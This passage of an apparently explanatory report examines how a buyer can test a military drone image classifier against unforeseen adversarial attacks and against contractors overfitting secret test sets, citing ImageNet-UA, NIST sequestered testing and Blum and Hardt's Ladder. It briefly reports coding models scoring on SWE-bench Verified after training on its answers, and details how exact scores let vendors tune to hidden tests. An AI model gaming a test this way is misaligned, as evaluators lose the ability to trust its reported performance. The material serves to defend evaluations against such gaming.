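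| Air Force program | Unrepresentative test | A different sensor angle | No |
| XM16E1 | Unrepresentative test, known to both sides | The Army's own ammunition | No |
| Volkswagen diesels | Deliberate cheating | Ordinary driving | No |
| Other diesel cars | Mostly lawful optimization | Ordinary driving | No |
| SWE-bench Verified | Unrepresentative test, with no evidence of intent | Problems absent from training | No |
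| Spoof detectors | Lawful optimization | A new material | Yes |

The categories describe what the supplier did, which a buyer can't always tell from the product. A drone contractor who multiplies the model's raw scores by 100 to make PGD fail, without telling the buyer, is doing something close to what Volkswagen did. Another contractor might get a milder version of the same result from ordinary training without noticing. Both models could pass the test in the clause. The contractor's intent affects what the buyer can claim in court, but not how safe the model is to use.

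For the rifle and the cars, normal use determined how often the weakness mattered. A buyer could estimate that frequency from the share of ball powder in the supply system or from a sample of ordinary trips, and make the test more representative. This doesn't work against an enemy, because the buyer can infer little from today's most common attack about the one an enemy will choose after studying the classifier. Testers have to search for the worst case instead, which is much harder than matching average use.

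These cases overstate the danger to a drone classifier in one respect. Customers always drove their Volkswagens outside the laboratory, whereas an enemy may never attack the classifier, or may attack it badly. A weakness in digital images may also be impossible to exploit in the field, as RAND found with its printed patches at higher altitudes.

These weaknesses came to light because Colt warned the Army, university researchers measured Volkswagen's cars, and OpenAI examined its own models. But an enemy who finds a pattern that hides trucks from the drone classifier has a strong reason to keep it secret until a battle where it matters, and until then the buyer's records would show a classifier that works.

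## Held-out attacks

A buyer can look for such a weakness before an enemy does by adding to the acceptance test an attack that the contractor didn't know about and didn't train against. Public rankings of robust models generally don't do this. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind the best-known ranking, presents matching threat models in training and testing as a feature. This makes the comparison fair, but it can't show how a model performs under other threat models.

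### From a new random seed to a new kind of attack

The held-out attack can differ from the named one slightly or a great deal. The table runs from the smallest difference to the largest.

| What the buyer withholds | Example for the drone clause | What the contractor can still fit the model to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed | New random starting points for PGD | The attack and all its settings |
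| Settings | Steps, step size and loss function, drawn on the day | PGD in general |
| Algorithm | A search that uses no gradients | Any L∞ change up to 8/255 |
| Budget | 12/255 | Changes spread thinly over the image |
| Norm | L2 or L0 | Small changes to separate pixel values |
| Family | Stickers, fog, bent shapes | Whatever the published threat model covers |

Withholding only the seed achieves very little. Wong and colleagues got almost the same accuracy from one random start as from ten.

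In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) measured the last three rungs on a single network. They trained it on CIFAR-10 against L∞ noise of 8/255, then let the attacker choose, for each image, between that noise and one other kind of attack.

| Attacker may use | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| L∞ noise up to 8/255 | 47.5% |
| L∞ noise up to 12/255 | 28.1% |
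| The original noise or L2 changes up to 1 | 24.9% |
| The original noise or spatial distortion | 4.4% |
| The original noise or recoloring | 47.5% |
| Any of these | 2.5% |

Spatial distortion, which bends shapes by moving pixels slightly, reduced the network's accuracy to nearly zero. Recoloring is also a new attack family, but it caused no additional errors. A family can look very different from the named attack and still add nothing to the test, at least at the strength the tester picked. A buyer should try each candidate family on a model trained only against the named attack, and keep the ones that lower the model's score.

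### A score for unseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduced a benchmark for the top rung of this ladder. The benchmark's 2023 revision, ImageNet-UA, has nineteen attacks outside the usual norms, eighteen of them new.

All nineteen attacks work in the same way. Each applies a visual effect with adjustable settings to the picture. In the Snow attack, for example, the settings are the brightness levels of individual snowflakes. PGD then adjusts the settings, within a limit, until the model gets the picture wrong. In symbols, the altered image is $A(x,\delta)$, where $A$ is the effect, $x$ is the original picture, and $\delta$ holds the settings, whose size must stay within $\varepsilon$.

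Eight of the attacks count toward the score, called Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy or UA2:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f)=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{A}|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf{A}}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f)$$

Here $\mathbf{A}$ is the set of eight attacks, and $\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f)$ is the accuracy of model $f$ under attack $A$ at strength $\epsilon_A$. The score is a plain average. A ResNet-50, a common medium-sized network, trained against L∞ noise of 8/255 had these accuracies:

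| Wood | Snow | Glitch | Elastic | JPEG | Pixel | Gabor | Kaleidoscope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.9% | 15.6% | 14.4% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

They add up to 79.7, so UA2 is 79.7 / 8, or 10.0%.

Each attack comes in low, medium and high strengths, with a score for each. Kaufmann and colleagues normally report the medium score, and they ran a study with human viewers to check that pictures altered at that strength still show the same thing.

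Under the benchmark's rules, developers must let the attacker compute gradients and must not use the eight test attacks to build the defense. They can use the other eleven attacks for tuning. Nothing enforces the ban on using the test attacks. Trusting developers to follow it is good enough for academic research, but not for a contract worth millions.

### How models trained against L∞ noise scored

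The table compares some of the models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested. The L∞ column gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 4/255.

| Model | No attack | L∞ | UA2 | Worst of the eight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, no adversarial training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L∞ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, trained against L2 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
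| ConvNeXt-base, trained against L∞ | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% | 2.5% |
| ViT-base, trained against L∞ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, no adversarial training | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

L∞ training helped against attacks the network had never seen, raising the ResNet-50's UA2 from 1.6% to 10.0%. But accuracy under a familiar kind of attack is a poor predictor of accuracy under other kinds. The large ConvNeXt-V2 failed on every image under L∞ noise, yet its UA2 was almost twice that of the L∞-trained ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-V2 is also newer and bigger, so the comparison isn't clean. DINOv2, a model pretrained on a very large collection of unlabeled pictures, scored best. These figures are from 2023, and a buyer should expect current models to do better.

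Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because it averaged 13.9% across eight attacks, compared with 10.0% for L∞ training. For this pair of networks, the whole lead comes from the JPEG attack, where the L2 network scored 39.7% and the L∞ network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, the L2 network averaged 10.2% and the L∞ network 10.4%. On CIFAR-10, L2 training led by about four points in one comparison and the two methods were level in another. The evidence for L2 is therefore weaker than the overall averages suggest, and a buyer who builds a pool of held-out attacks should recompute the ranking with each attack left out in turn.

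### Two gaps between training and the field

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal formally defined the problem. A contractor trains against a source threat model $S$, which assigns to each image the set of altered versions that the training attack may produce. The enemy uses a target threat model $T$. The enemy is unforeseen if $T$ is a strict superset of $S$, meaning that the enemy can do everything the training attack could do and more. Kaufmann's benchmark requires only that the test attacks differ from the training attacks.

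Write $L_S(f)$ for the model's expected loss under the worst change in $S$, $L_T(f)$ for the same under $T$, and $\hat L_S(f)$ for the average the contractor measures on its training images. The contractor sees only $\hat L_S(f)$, and the soldiers get $L_T(f)$. The difference splits into two gaps:

$$\text{sample gap}=L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f),\qquad \text{threat model gap}=L_T(f)-L_S(f)$$

The sample gap is ordinary overfitting to the training images, and the threat model gap is the extra loss a buyer risks by naming the attack. If the loss is the error rate, the CIFAR-10 network above has an error of 52.5% on new images under its training attack and 95.6% when the attacker can also bend shapes. If its error on the training images were 40%, the sample gap would be 12.5 points and the threat model gap 43.1 points. Rerunning the named attack on new images would reveal only the sample gap.

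Dai and colleagues also prove a limit on the threat model gap. Treat the model as a feature extractor $h$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, followed by a classifier that reads the list. Then

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\right]$$

The constant $\sigma$ limits how fast the classifier's output can change as the features change, and $\rho$ does the same for the loss as the output changes. The expectation, called variation, is the average over images of the largest distance an attacker can create between the features of two altered versions of the same image. The proof compares the worst version of an image under $T$ with the worst under $S$. Both lie in $T$, so their features differ by at most the maximum in the formula, and their losses differ by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that maximum.

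The contractor can't compute this limit because it doesn't know $T$. It can reduce the variation over $S$ and hope that the variation over $T$ falls too. Dai and colleagues prove that the two variations are linked for linear feature extractors and attacks limited by a norm. For neural networks, they have only measurements, in which the larger variation stayed below a modest multiple of the smaller one across 315 saved versions of a network and four pairings of L∞ and L2 attacks. They warn that the limit can be loose and may predict actual losses poorly.

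Adding a penalty for variation to adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 4.4% to 18.6% when the attacker could also bend shapes. Accuracy under the training attack rose only from 47.5% to 48.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. This method would barely improve a contractor's test score under the drone clause, and any customer who tried the product on ordinary pictures would notice the lower accuracy.

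### Defenses built for attacks nobody named

In 2021, Azizmalayeri and Rohban, in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*, removed the fixed budget from training. Their training attack maximizes the loss minus a penalty proportional to the L2 size of the change, so it makes larger changes to images the model classifies confidently and smaller changes to difficult ones. Training therefore has no constant, such as 0.3, that could become built into the network's weights. The researchers adjusted rival methods to similar accuracy on unaltered images, which makes the comparison fairer than most. Their method gained an average of 5.9 points on unseen attacks on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on ImageNet-100.

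Kaufmann and colleagues found an improvement that takes less compute. PixMix, which blends training images with heavily patterned ones, reached a UA2 of only 15.0% by itself on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. But adding it to L∞ training at 8/255 raised UA2 from 41.4% to 47.4% and also improved accuracy on unaltered images.

More recent defenses also claim to generalize, and how far to trust that claim depends on what the developers held out. *Robustness Tokens* (2025) adds a few learned inputs to a pretrained vision transformer and trains them against PGD. Under AutoAttack, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 1.8% to 60.1% for the large DINOv2 model and from 0.5% to 29.5% for the small one. This test holds out an attack algorithm, though two of AutoAttack's four parts are versions of PGD. The description also suggests that the researchers computed the attacked images on the original models,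 not the defended ones. An enemy who can attack the delivered product directly would probably do more damage.

*Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) describes a defense that repairs attacked images before they reach the classifier. Its developers tested it against seven attacks and kept one of them, DeepFool, out of training. Accuracy improved under DeepFool too, but one held-out attack is a small sample. DeepFool also looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, which may be the easiest kind to repair.

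Purification, which means cleaning the image first, appeals to buyers worried about unknown attacks because the purifier doesn't need examples of them. But earlier purifiers rely on a generative model of what normal pictures look like, and *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that one trained on CIFAR-10 did much worse on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. On CIFAR-10 with L∞ noise of 8/255, adversarial training also held up better than those purifiers when the tester switched between PGD and AutoAttack. The paper's own method doesn't use a pretrained model, and the paper reports comparable robustness on both collections. A drone buyer should ask which pictures a purifier learned from, and hold out a region or a season along with the attack.

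*Generalist++* (2025) combines several learners trained for different tasks, and its developers report better resistance to "OOD" (out-of-distribution) attacks. These attacks were changes such as brightness and blur that nobody had optimized against the model. Kaufmann and colleagues found that scores on a standard benchmark of such corruptions track performance against the unoptimized versions of their attacks, while the optimized versions behaved more like ordinary adversarial noise. Good results on blurred pictures are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an enemy who optimizes attacks against it.

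*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses a broader test that includes AutoAttack's four attacks under each of three norms, plus common corruptions, but it warns that robustness to synthetic changes may not carry over to natural ones. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that robustness learned at one attack budget still generalizes poorly to others. The usual workaround is to keep a separate model for each budget, which is awkward on a drone because the next attacker's budget can't be known in advance.

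### Drawing attack families by lot

Suppose the buyer lists twelve families of attack and draws three at random on the day of the test. A contractor has made its model robust to four of the twelve. There are 220 ways to choose three families out of twelve and only 4 ways to choose three out of the contractor's four, so the chance that the contractor has covered all three is 4/220, or 1.8%. With nine families covered, the chance is 84/220, or 38%. In general, with $n$ families, $m$ drawn and $k$ covered, it is

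$$\binom{k}{m}\Big/\binom{n}{m}$$

| Families covered, out of 12 | Buyer draws 1 | Buyer draws 3 | Buyer draws 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 33% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 9 | 75% | 38% | 9% |
| 11 | 92% | 75% | 50% |

These are also the chances of passing if every family is equally likely to be drawn, the contractor can't predict the draw, and the model must pass all three. The calculation also assumes that the model always passes on covered families and always fails on the rest.

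That last assumption is the weakest. If the model has a 30% chance of passing each uncovered family, independently of the others, a contractor that covered four families passes 14% of the time, and one that covered nine passes 54% of the time. Families also overlap. The L2-trained ResNet-50 scored 39.7% against JPEG without training on it, so a contractor that covers L2 noise may need little extra work to cover JPEG. The twelve listed families may amount to seven or eight separate problems.

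As the last row shows, a random draw of three attacks misses a model's only weakness 75% of the time, and an enemy needs only one. A buyer who wants to be sure of finding it has to run all twelve attacks.

### Choosing families that matter to the mission

The Kaleidoscope attack covers a picture with randomly colored polygons, and the Wood attack overlays the rings of a tree trunk. An enemy seems unlikely to do either to a drone's camera. A contractor whose model failed on Wood could reasonably object that the buyer had rejected a good product over a danger that doesn't exist.

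The buyer can prevent the argument by publishing the threat model and admitting an attack family to the pool only if it fits that model. For the drone classifier, the sorting might go as follows, though an imagery specialist could well dispute some rows.

| Family | How it could get into the picture | Use in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stickers and painted patterns | The enemy puts them on the vehicle | Pass or fail, with the pattern optimized against the model |
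| Fog, snow and smoke | Weather, or smoke that the enemy can place only roughly | Pass or fail, with random patterns |
| Bent shapes | Vibration and lens faults | Pass or fail, with random distortions |
| Noise on every pixel | The enemy breaks into the sensor or the data link | Pass or fail only if the threat model includes a break-in |
| Wood and Kaleidoscope | No obvious way | Diagnosis only |

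An optimized attack is a much harsher test than a random version of the same effect. The optimized Snow attack adjusts the brightness of every snowflake, which nobody can do in the real world, so it is harsher than any real snowfall or any real enemy. Kaufmann and colleagues found that their attacks had only a moderate effect before optimization but caused large drops in accuracy after it.

Strict sorting may leave out an attack that an enemy could use, because the buyer is guessing what an enemy can do. Running a few implausible attacks for information, without making the contract depend on them, would at least show whether the model is unusually fragile.

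### A pass mark for attacks the contractor has never seen

The drone clause requires 60% under the named attack. No model in the table above reaches 30% on UA2, so a buyer who kept the same mark for held-out families might find that no model qualifies. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) ran 180 attacks on 16 models and found that none beat random guessing (10% on CIFAR-10) on its worst attack. Part of the reason is probably that no single model can resist certain attacks together, as Tramèr and Boneh's theorem suggests.

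Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue for separate limits. They define a resilient defense using four numbers, illustrated below with invented values for the drone classifier.

| Limit | Symbol | Drone classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error on unaltered images | $\delta_c$ | 15% |
| Error under attacks already known | $\delta_k$ | 40% |
| Error under a new attack | $\delta_u$, at least as large as $\delta_k$ | 70% |
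| Time to bring the new attack's error down to $\delta_k$ | $\Delta t$ | 30 days |

They don't say how to choose the values. One way is to test a few reference models against the pool before bidding opens, including one trained only against the named attack. The pass mark for unseen attacks should be higher than that model's score, because otherwise the held-out test would accept the kind of product it was meant to catch. With Kaufmann's eight attacks and the ResNet-50s, the L∞ network would fail at a mark of 12% and the L2 network would pass. If the buyer left JPEG out of the pool, both would fail at the same mark.

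An average also lets a model offset a very low score on one family with good scores on others, so the buyer should add a minimum for each family. Some families are harder than others, so a single minimum would be unfair. *advex uar*, Kang, Sun and colleagues' public code for the earlier version of the benchmark, includes models trained against each of its attacks. A buyer could base each minimum on the scores of these models. For example, if a model trained against fog scores 70% on the fog test, a minimum of 35% would require the contractor to reach half the score known to be possible.

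### How held-out attacks run out

The same public code shows contractors where a buyer is likely to look for attacks, and they can download the attacks along with the strengths at which to run them. The buyer benefits if contractors respond by making their models robust to fog in general. But if they train only against the fog that one program generates, the test works as if the buyer had named the attack in advance. The buyer can reduce this risk by writing a new version of the attack. The method used by Kaufmann and colleagues makes this fairly easy, because the buyer has to program only the visual effect and can use PGD for the search.

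A held-out attack also loses its value as a test once a contractor learns what it was. Take the contractor that covered four families out of twelve and failed when the buyer drew three others. If it trains against those three and the buyer draws again from the same twelve, its chance of having covered the whole draw rises from 1.8% to 16%. If it then fails on three new families and trains against those too, the chance rises to 55%. If the buyer replaces every revealed family with one the contractor hasn't covered, the chance never rises above 1.8%, but the buyer has to come up with three new families after each round of testing.

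Once an attack has been revealed, the buyer should move it to the named list, where the stricter limit for known attacks applies, rather than discard it. Dai and colleagues assume in *Position* that an attacker's knowledge only grows, since an enemy who has discovered an attack can always use it again.

Buyers can keep held-out attacks useful for longer by reporting only a pass or a failure and keeping the attacks secret, although repeated verdicts also leak information about the test. A contractor that has lost a sale will want to know which attack beat its model, and it needs that information to fix the product. To get a better classifier, the buyer may have to disclose the attack, which is then no longer held out.

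## Secret test sets and how repeated testing uses them up

Buyers have much more experience hiding test images than hiding attacks. A secret test set consists of images and labels that the contractor never sees. Government evaluators often call it sequestered data, and they have run such tests for decades. Secrecy keeps the contractor from training on the test images, even by accident, as happened when coding models were trained on answers from SWE-bench Verified. But the contractor learns a little about the hidden images from every result the buyer reports, so the test becomes less reliable with repeated use.

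### How NIST keeps its face images secret

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition software from around the world. Developers send their software to NIST, which holds the test images. *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes the process for a test on video. Developers sign an agreement, wrap their software in an interface published by NIST, run it through a validation package, encrypt the submission, and send NIST a download link.

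Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, explain the rules for NIST's continuing tests. Validation only confirms that the software gives the same outputs at NIST as in the developer's laboratory, and the validation images may look nothing like the test images. NIST supplies no training images, and the software may not adapt to the images it processes. The software also may not contact a server, and if NIST detects an attempt, it stops all of that organization's tests and deletes its reports.

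Developers still learn a lot about the test. NIST tells them that the people in the pictures range in age from a few months to at least 90 years, and that the eyes in a mugshot will be 40 to 300 pixels apart. After testing, it publishes error rates for whole datasets, population groups and image types.

Each developer may submit one algorithm every four months, so 20 submissions take more than six years. Grother and colleagues say the rule is meant to save computing and "to limit the rate at which developers can tune to the test data". NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* page (2016) still listed the rule after an April 2025 update. Developers must also email from their organization's own address and have a real web presence, which makes it harder to submit extra algorithms under another name.

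A drone buyer could copy most of these rules, but not NIST's form of delivery. NIST looks only at each algorithm's outputs. The 20-step PGD attack in the drone clause needs gradients, so the buyer must have the model's weights, or at least software that returns gradients. If the contract lets the contractor deliver a sealed program, the buyer can run only attacks that work from outputs.

Some evaluators send the developer unlabeled images and score the labels it returns. In an ordinary accuracy test, this keeps the correct labels secret, although the images are no longer secret afterward. The method doesn't suit a robustness test, because the tester has to compute each altered image from the model itself. The developer would therefore have to run the attack in its own laboratory, on images it could keep.

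### A testbed for other kinds of model

In July 2026, NIST extended sequestered testing to a wider range of models with its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Participation is voluntary, as Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports. Data providers contribute a dataset that nobody else can get and a task to perform on it, and model providers submit models. The program's purposes include serving as a neutral third party and keeping test data out of training data (NIST, 2026).

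NIST's *AITE Overview* describes the program's first three tests. One has 641 trials on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), another has 10,000 on variants in the human genome, and the third has 3,000 on recognizing public safety events in images. NIST posts the results under the submitters' names, with a measure of uncertainty beside each score.

The public safety test is the closest to the drone clause, but NIST doesn't describe any of the three as including an attack. A defense agency could perhaps contribute drone images as a data provider. The images would have to be unclassified, because NIST's *AITE FAQ* says data and models will be protected only as controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified. The FAQ also says that a model may perform differently on new tasks than on these.

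### Hiding the conditions as well as the pictures

A secret set can be too similar to the training images to reveal much. This problem arose in the 1990s in MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a DARPA and Air Force program to recognize vehicles in radar images. Evaluators withheld part of the data from the developers and distinguished standard operating conditions, which were close to those in the training images, from extended operating conditions. *MSTAR Extended Operating Conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) describes the extended ones. A tank might have its turret turned or a hatch open, stand partly behind cover, be a different version of the same model, or appear at a steeper radar angle.

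If each of these five differences can take four values, there are 1,024 combinations, too many for any program to photograph every vehicle in all of them. A developer therefore has to build a system that can handle combinations missing from its training data.

The government later released some of the MSTAR images, and the usual experiment on them is much easier. Researchers train on pictures taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test on pictures taken at 15 degrees. Neural networks had passed 99% accuracy by 2016. Some of that accuracy probably comes from the ground around the vehicles. Each vehicle generally stood in the same spot for both sets of pictures, and researchers have found that a classifier can often identify the vehicle from the background alone. Keeping the 15-degree pictures secret wouldn't have exposed this shortcut, because it works on them too.

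NIST has since hidden conditions in a test of software that finds activities in security video. For known facilities, developers could use camera models and a 3D model of the site while building their systems. For unknown facilities, the software received less of this information, and only during the test, according to NIST's *ActEV 2021 SDL Evaluation Plan* (2021). It also had to find surprise activities. A drone buyer could likewise withhold from bidders all images from one region, season or camera, and report the score on those images separately.

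### The Pentagon's request for "gaming resistance"

In March 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies to propose a shared system for testing AI models. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a partner in the program, called Mystic Depot. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*, officials want software that can run tests on classified and disconnected networks. They also want a method for writing benchmarks at the unclassified, secret and top secret levels, and it must address "gaming resistance". Companies had 13 days to respond. No award seems to have been publicly announced by early October.

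Other requirements make that resistance harder to achieve. The government intends to use the system across several programs, and an announced aim is "continuously assessing new models against mission-specific benchmarks as they are released" (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*). A benchmark used this way could produce hundreds of results a year, many for successive versions of the same vendor's model. Classification would keep the questions from outsiders, but vendors that received their scores would still learn from them.

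### What a pass or a failure gives away

Suppose a contractor's drone classifier has a true robust accuracy of 58.5% under the named attack, just below the 60% pass mark. On a random sample of 2,000 images, its score has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points, so it passes about 9% of the time.

If the buyer allows 20 tries and uses fresh images for each, the chance of passing at least once is

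$$1-(1-0.09)^{20}\approx 0.85$$

Reusing the same secret images lowers this figure, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same images. If the 2,000 images happen to be slightly hard for the first version, they will probably be slightly hard for the next version too. In the table, two versions "differ" on an image when one gets it right and the other gets it wrong. Every version has a true robust accuracy of 58.5%.

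| Images and versions | Correlation between scores | Chance of passing within 5 tries | Within 20 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh images for every try | 0 | 38% | 85% |
| Same images, versions differ on 24% | 0.5 | 27% | 49% |
| Same images, versions differ on 10% | 0.8 | 19% | 29% |
| Same images, same version | 1 | 9% | 9% |

This is partly a reason to reuse the images if the buyer reports only pass or fail. Until the contractor passes, every verdict is "fail", so it can't use the verdicts to tailor its revisions to the hidden images. Its chance of passing is at most the sum of its chances on each try. For versions with a true robust accuracy of 56%, that sum is well under 1% even after 20 tries. A buyer that reports only pass or fail can therefore accept a model that is slightly too weak, but will hardly ever accept one that is much too weak.

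If the buyer used 20,000 images instead of 2,000, the 58.5% model would pass less than once in 100,000 tries. A buyer that can't get more images can raise the pass mark. Requiring 1,228 correct answers instead of 1,200 would limit the model's chance of passing at least once in 20 tries to about 9%, although some models that truly exceed 60% would then fail. The contract can also limit the number of tries.

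### What an exact score gives away

Exact scores are much more useful to a contractor than verdicts. Suppose the buyer reports how many of the 2,000 images the model got right. The contractor makes a small revision that changes the result on 20 images, on average half of them for the better. The revision doesn't improve robustness in general, but by luck the score might rise by four or fall by six. The contractor keeps the revision only if the score rises.

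Each revision adds about 1.8 correct images on average, because the contractor keeps only the changes that happen to raise the score. After 20 revisions the gain is about 35 images, or 1.8 percentage points, which raises the model's chance of passing from 9% to nearly 60%. The engineers may sincerely believe that they have been improving the model, but its true robust accuracy is still 58.5%.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a more extreme version that needs no real model. Suppose the drone test has only two labels, truck and no truck, and involves no attack. The contractor submits 400 classifiers that guess at random. Each gets about half of the images right, give or take a percentage point. The contractor discards those that scored below half and labels each image by a majority vote of the remaining 200 or so.

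Each of the remaining classifiers guessed right on slightly more than half of the secret images, about 50.9%. Their luck adds up in the vote, which scores about 60% on the secret images and 50% on any others. Picking the best single classifier out of the 400 would have produced only about 53%. With $k$ submissions and $n$ images, the two gains grow roughly as

$$\text{majority vote: }\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\qquad\qquad \text{best single submission: }\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

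The contractor can do this without seeing the images. Each classifier can compute its guess by scrambling the pixel values, so it always gives the same picture the same guess, and each submission uses a different scramble. The trick is harder to play on a robustness test because PGD changes the pixels, and a scramble that is sensitive to small changes would then produce a different guess. A buyer would also notice 400 useless submissions. The small revisions are the greater danger because they look like ordinary engineering.

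### Reporting less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, also called the Ladder, is to announce a new score only when it clearly beats the previous best. If $s_t$ is the true score of submission $t$ on the secret images and η is a chosen step, the buyer reports

$$R_t=\begin{cases}s_t \text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of } \eta & \text{if } s_t>R_{t-1}+\eta\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With a step of one percentage point, a contractor whose best reported score is 58% is told "58%" again for a revision that scores 58.3%, and is told "59%" only once a version scores above 59%. The small revisions in the example above change the score by about 0.2 points each, so the contractor could no longer tell which ones happened to raise it. The random guessers would all get nearly the same report, so the contractor couldn't sort them by score for the vote.

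Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the reported best stays close to the true accuracy of the best model submitted so far. Apart from a constant factor, the error is at most

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

The number of submissions hardly affects the bound, because it appears only inside the logarithm. But the guarantee is weak for small test sets. With 2,000 images and a constant of 1, the formula gives an error bound of 17 percentage points for 20 submissions and 19 for 400. The Ladder presumably does better in practice, since the bound covers the worst case, but a buyer can't cite the theorem to defend a decision that depends on a 1.5-point difference.

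Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) proposed another method in *The Reusable Holdout*. It requires a second set of images that the contractor may see, such as its rehearsal set. The evaluator scores the model on both sets and compares the results.

- If the two scores are close, the evaluator reports only the rehearsal score. The contractor already knew that number, so it learns almost nothing about the secret images.
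- If they differ by more than a threshold, the evaluator reports the secret score with a little random noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget of such answers. When the budget runs out, the evaluator retires the secret set.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 63% in rehearsal and 61% on the secret images, the evaluator reports 63%. If it scores 66% and 58.5%, the evaluator might report 59%, and the contractor learns that the model has overfitted to the rehearsal set. The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold, so that no single image has much influence on an answer.

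Dwork and colleagues showed the effect on artificial data with nothing to learn, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%. They had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 secret ones, each with 10,000 random attributes. An analyst who used the secret examples in the usual way to choose 500 attributes got a classifier that scored about 63% on both sets. When the analyst used the secret examples through the new method, the measured accuracy on them was about 50%, which is correct.

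Their guarantee covers $m$ questions, of which at most $B$ reveal overfitting. To keep every answer within τ of the truth, the number of secret images has to be roughly

$$n \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\sqrt{B}\,\log m}{\tau^2}$$

leaving out constants and smaller factors. For 100 questions, a budget of four and an error of 5 points, this comes to about 3,700 images, nearly twice as many as the drone test has.

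Random noise is hard to justify in an acceptance test because it could make a contractor lose its payment. Both methods are better suited to the months before acceptance, when the contractor wants feedback on its progress. The buyer could split its secret images into two sets at the start, using one to give feedback by either method and the other only once, for the final verdict. It could also ask the contractor to predict its final score. A score far below the prediction would suggest that the contractor had overfitted to the images it could see.

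### Well-used benchmarks have held up better than the theory predicts

Researchers have tested models on the same public images for years and reported exact scores each time. If small lucky gains accumulated as they do in the example, those scores should be badly inflated by now.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether reuse of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets had inflated models' scores. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They concluded that the scores fell because the new images were slightly harder, not because of reuse. If reuse had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most old results to learn from. Instead, the models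 kept nearly the same order on the new images, and those with the highest scores on the old images tended to lose less than the others.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. As Truong and colleagues describe, Kaggle gives contestants public feedback from one test set while they work and decides the final ranking on another, hidden set. Roelofs and colleagues compared the scores on the two sets and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

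One reason may be the shared luck in the table above. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that ImageNet models make many of the same mistakes, so many submissions amount to far fewer independent tries.

These results are good evidence that ordinary reuse of a test set usually doesn't inflate scores much. They are less reassuring about a contract, mainly because a small gain can lift a score over the pass mark. A gain of 1.5 points would be minor overfitting on Kaggle, but on the drone test it decides whether the contractor gets paid. Chance also affects scores more on a small test. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the standard deviation of a score is at most about 0.2 points, compared with 1.1 for the drone test.

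The incentives differ too. Kaggle contestants knew that a hidden set would decide the ranking, so anyone who overfitted to the public set was likely to drop in the final results. A contractor that retakes an acceptance test on the same images only needs to pass and faces no later check. But a contractor might get five tries, while a popular contest receives thousands of entries. If the buyer reports only pass or fail and allows few tries, reusing the test set is probably a minor problem.

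Buyers who regularly replace their secret images can also change the test's difficulty by accident. In the ImageNet study, skilled researchers tried to reproduce a test set and still changed the scores by more than 10 points. A contractor that failed on the second set could fairly complain that the buyer had made the test harder. The buyer can avoid most of this problem by collecting one large pool of images at the start and drawing each test set from it at random. Otherwise, it should run a few unchanged reference models on the old and new sets and adjust the pass mark for any difference in scores. ExecutiveGov reports that Mystic Depot's benchmarks are to include baselines from open models, which could serve this purpose.

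### A known attack on secret images

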